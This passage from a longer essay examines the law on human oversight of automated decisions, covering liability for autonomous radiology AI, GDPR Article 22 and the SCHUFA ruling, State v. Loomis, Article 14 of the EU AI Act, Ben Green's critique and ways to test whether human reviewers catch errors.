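A 2013 EU directive requires every medical exposure to radiation to take place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, which includes clinical evaluation of the outcome. Under a strict interpretation, a doctor or other qualified professional would have to evaluate every X-ray, but under a looser one, the practitioner could take responsibility for a program that does the evaluation. Countries that want to allow autonomous reporting would do well to specify which interpretation applies, because a radiologist might otherwise be responsible for images that no radiologist has seen.

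### Who is liable when no doctor looked

American patients who sue over a missed diagnosis normally sue a physician. Christoph Wald of the American College of Radiology explains in Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025) that the radiologist is liable because a licensed physician has to approve the AI's findings. An autonomous program works without that approval, so the company behind IDx-DR has accepted liability for its program's performance, but no general American rule requires other companies to do the same.

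The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by a defect even if they were not careless. Lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under the previous directive, from 1985.

A woman whose cancer the program missed would have to prove that the program was defective and that the defect harmed her. The new directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect is likely.

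The legal test for a defect is whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect. No screening test finds every cancer, so a missed cancer does not by itself prove a defect. Suppose two programs each clear 100,000 mammograms, and 30 missed cancers would be normal. One program misses 30 and the other misses 60. The 30 women whose cancers the first program missed would probably have no claim against its maker. The 60 women whose cancers the second missed could argue that it was defective, but it would have missed about half of those cancers even if it had worked normally, and it may be impossible to tell which half.

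The directive doesn't cover medical services, so claims against hospitals depend on each country's negligence law. A hospital could be at fault, for example, for using a program on patients its certificate excludes or for ignoring a warning that its recall rate had changed. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

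Where a radiologist does look, the threat of a lawsuit can affect the quality of the check. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked more than 1,300 American adults to imagine that they were jurors. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and the patient was suing. The table gives the share who sided with the patient:

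| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

Participants blamed the radiologist much more when the AI had been right. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong gave the radiologist little or no protection from blame. In the brain bleed case, participants became more lenient if they learned how often the AI's flags were false.

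A radiologist who expects jurors to think this way has a reason to accept every flag. Doing so would send healthy patients for further tests, which is one of the main things the radiologist's review is meant to prevent. A hospital could reduce the pressure by recording the program's false alarm rate and the radiologist's reasons for dismissing a flag, so that a jury would see both.

An earlier experiment suggests that following AI can also protect doctors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found that potential jurors judged a physician more favourably for accepting an AI's advice to give standard care. Physicians who rejected advice to depart from standard care got no comparable benefit. In both experiments, participants read short scenarios and answered alone. Real juries hear experts and deliberate, so they may decide differently.

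### Automated decisions in European data law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

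The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A German bank had refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

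If SCHUFA's score had not counted as a decision, the applicant would have had nobody useful to complain to. The bank didn't know how the score had been calculated, and SCHUFA, which did know, could have said that the bank made the decision. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells risk scores to a welfare office.

In the SCHUFA case, the court did not specify how much a decision must depend on a score to "draw strongly" on it. How often people agree with a recommendation is a poor measure of that dependence. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendations nearly as often when the judge had not seen them as when the judge had. A better measure is how often the decision would change if only the score changed. In SCHUFA, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

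The GDPR doesn't apply when police or criminal courts handle data about offences. A separate 2016 directive covers that work, and it prohibits solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person or have an adverse legal effect on them. A country can authorise such decisions by law if it gives people at least a right to human intervention. Data law alone might therefore not stop a European country from letting a program jail defendants, although the country's constitution and the right to a fair trial would be further obstacles.

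Article 22 gives health data extra protection. A solely automated decision can use it only with safeguards and either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Clearing a woman's mammogram probably counts as a significant decision, since it determines whether she gets further tests. If so, a screening programme that lets AI alone clear mammograms needs either each woman's explicit consent or such a law.

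Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened the rule on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British organisations may now make significant automated decisions more freely, provided that they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. The stricter rule still applies to health data and other sensitive information. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

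This makes it easier for a British authority to automate a benefit decision that uses no sensitive data than for a hospital to automate mammogram reading. That is odd if the main reason for requiring human decisions is to protect people from the state. It makes more sense as a privacy rule, because a scan reveals more about a person's body than a payslip does.

### State v. Loomis

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, so limits on risk scores come mostly from the constitutional right to due process and state law. In the leading case, Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a police officer. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years in prison.

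Loomis argued that he couldn't check the secret formula behind his COMPAS score and that the score described groups rather than him individually. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn judges that the formula is secret, that the score is based on group data, and that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minorities.

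These limits are hard to apply. The court also said a score can help a judge divert a low-risk offender from prison, but it is difficult to see how a judge could do that without using the score to decide whether to imprison someone. The requirement to give independent reasons is also easy to meet on paper, since judges' stated reasons may not be their real ones.

An appeal court therefore can't tell from one sentencing decision how much the score mattered. Wisconsin could find out by comparing large numbers of sentences, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia, but the ruling doesn't require it to.

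### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The most detailed law on human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

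- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation
- stop it safely

The EU AI Act's human oversight duties depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, a separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

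Article 14 requires a human to check each case only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The lawmakers could have required individual confirmation for medical images and reoffending scores too, but they didn't.

Vara therefore reads the Act as requiring a human "on the loop", who supervises the system rather than reviewing each case. This reading is probably right, although nobody can reverse the result of a mammogram that nobody opens. The people in charge can still switch the whole site back to radiologists, and Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate".

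Most imaging AI is high-risk under the AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the high-risk category covers medical AI that needs a notified body's assessment, which leaves out only a narrow group of simple devices. Manufacturers have to satisfy both the Act and medical device law, though the Commission can now limit duplicate requirements.

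In public administration and justice, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists as high-risk those systems that evaluate eligibility for public benefits, assess the risk of reoffending or help judges apply the law. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* gives reoffending scores used by criminal courts as one example. According to the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a program that drafts decisions in small claims cases is also high-risk, but one that transcribes hearings isn't.

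Recital 61 of the Act adds that in courts "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps judges interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself. Without this recital and the other laws that reserve judging to people, Article 14 might allow an AI judge under human supervision.

Harmful systems can also fall outside the Act because they aren't AI. Robodebt's income averaging was a rule that officials wrote, and the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR would cover a similar scheme in Europe, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

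None of the high-risk duties apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits, reoffending scores, courts | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

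Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Vara built its monitoring with the Act in mind, but a competitor that launched a similar program without it in 2027 would not yet be breaking Article 14. The program would still need a certificate under medical device law.

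The rules for medical AI could change again before they apply. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed regulating medical AI mainly under medical device law, with the AI Act playing only a limited part. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU.

### Ben Green's criticism

All these rules assume that a person who oversees an algorithm can catch its mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Of the 41 policies he examined, some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that people generally can't do what any of these policies require. They defer to algorithms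 when they shouldn't, and their overrides often make the result worse.

Green also objects that oversight makes bad systems easier to adopt. A government can answer complaints about a biased or secret algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the official gets the blame, although the agency chose the algorithm and the vendor built it. *Loomis* fits this description, because the court listed serious doubts about COMPAS and then relied on judges to take them into account.

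Article 14 addresses the problem more directly, since it mentions automation bias. But it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, and awareness alone may not help them much. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people trust accurate systems, which makes them less likely to notice when those systems fail. If so, oversight will become harder as AI improves.

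Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency proceeds. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency from the affected person, who now has to show that something went wrong.

The evidence on human reviewers supports Green's diagnosis more than it supports any one remedy. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm. Green would see this as a reason to question the whole arrangement, while someone who argues from accuracy would want to remove the judges. Who is right depends on whether the algorithm is good enough and whether the defendant is owed a human decision even if it is, and a test of oversight can't settle the second question.

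Green's standard would also be unfair if it applied only to algorithms. Courts never had to prove that judges' unaided bail decisions were good, and the New York study suggests that many weren't. An agency should have to compare the algorithm and reviewer together with both the existing process and the algorithm alone. Otherwise a strict rule could keep a worse system in place just because it is older.

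Defenders of human review reply that its failures come from poor design, which agencies can fix. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. In many existing arrangements, overseers lack at least one of these. The Dutch officials who examined childcare benefit applications, for instance, didn't know why the program had flagged an application.

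This reply is persuasive where people can improve on an algorithm. The best bail judges did, and radiologists who discuss the program's flags can dismiss most of its false alarms. But the reply supports Green's proposal more than it refutes it, because if good design makes oversight work, an agency with a good design should be able to prove that its oversight works.

### More than a rubber stamp

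European regulators' guidelines on Article 22 say that a human's involvement counts only if it is more than "a token gesture", and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar standard to Uber, which had dismissed drivers after its software detected possible fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

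A reviewer also needs time. An official who has to approve 300 benefit decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each, which isn't enough to compare a claim with a year of payslips. *EU AI Act human oversight* suggests that oversight may also exist in name only if overriding the system means asking a superior, or if nobody records overrides.

An official can have enough time and authority and still catch no errors, so the most convincing evidence that review works is a test with planted errors. A hospital or agency could, for example, add 20 cases with wrong recommendations to a reviewer's ordinary work and require the reviewer to correct at least four. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors has about a 98% chance of passing, while one who catches only 5%, and so approves nearly everything, has less than a 2% chance. The test should also include correct recommendations, because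 otherwise a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything.

Welfare offices, like radiology departments, can run such a test using files that specialists have already checked, since payslips and the law usually determine what a person should receive. If Australia had tested its process this way before launching Robodebt, it could have found that nobody was catching the averaging errors.

Courts have a harder task, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. They can instead withhold the score in a random share of cases, as the Wisconsin trial did. If the judge's decisions are nearly the same with and without the score, the judge is not simply following it, though the score may not be worth buying. If the judge's decisions change to match the score almost every time, the court should doubt that a person is really deciding.

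This kind of testing shouldn't be left to judges. *Judges-in-the-loop* notes that courts may make the judges who use an AI system responsible for overseeing it under the AI Act. A judge can question a score in a single case but sees too few cases to notice that the system overestimates the risk for young defendants. The court administration could notice this if it collected the results from every judge.

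Tests of human review also need repeating. The radiologists who used software to detect blood clots rejected far fewer of its findings by the second year, so a regulator that approved their review after a few months and never retested it would have missed this change.
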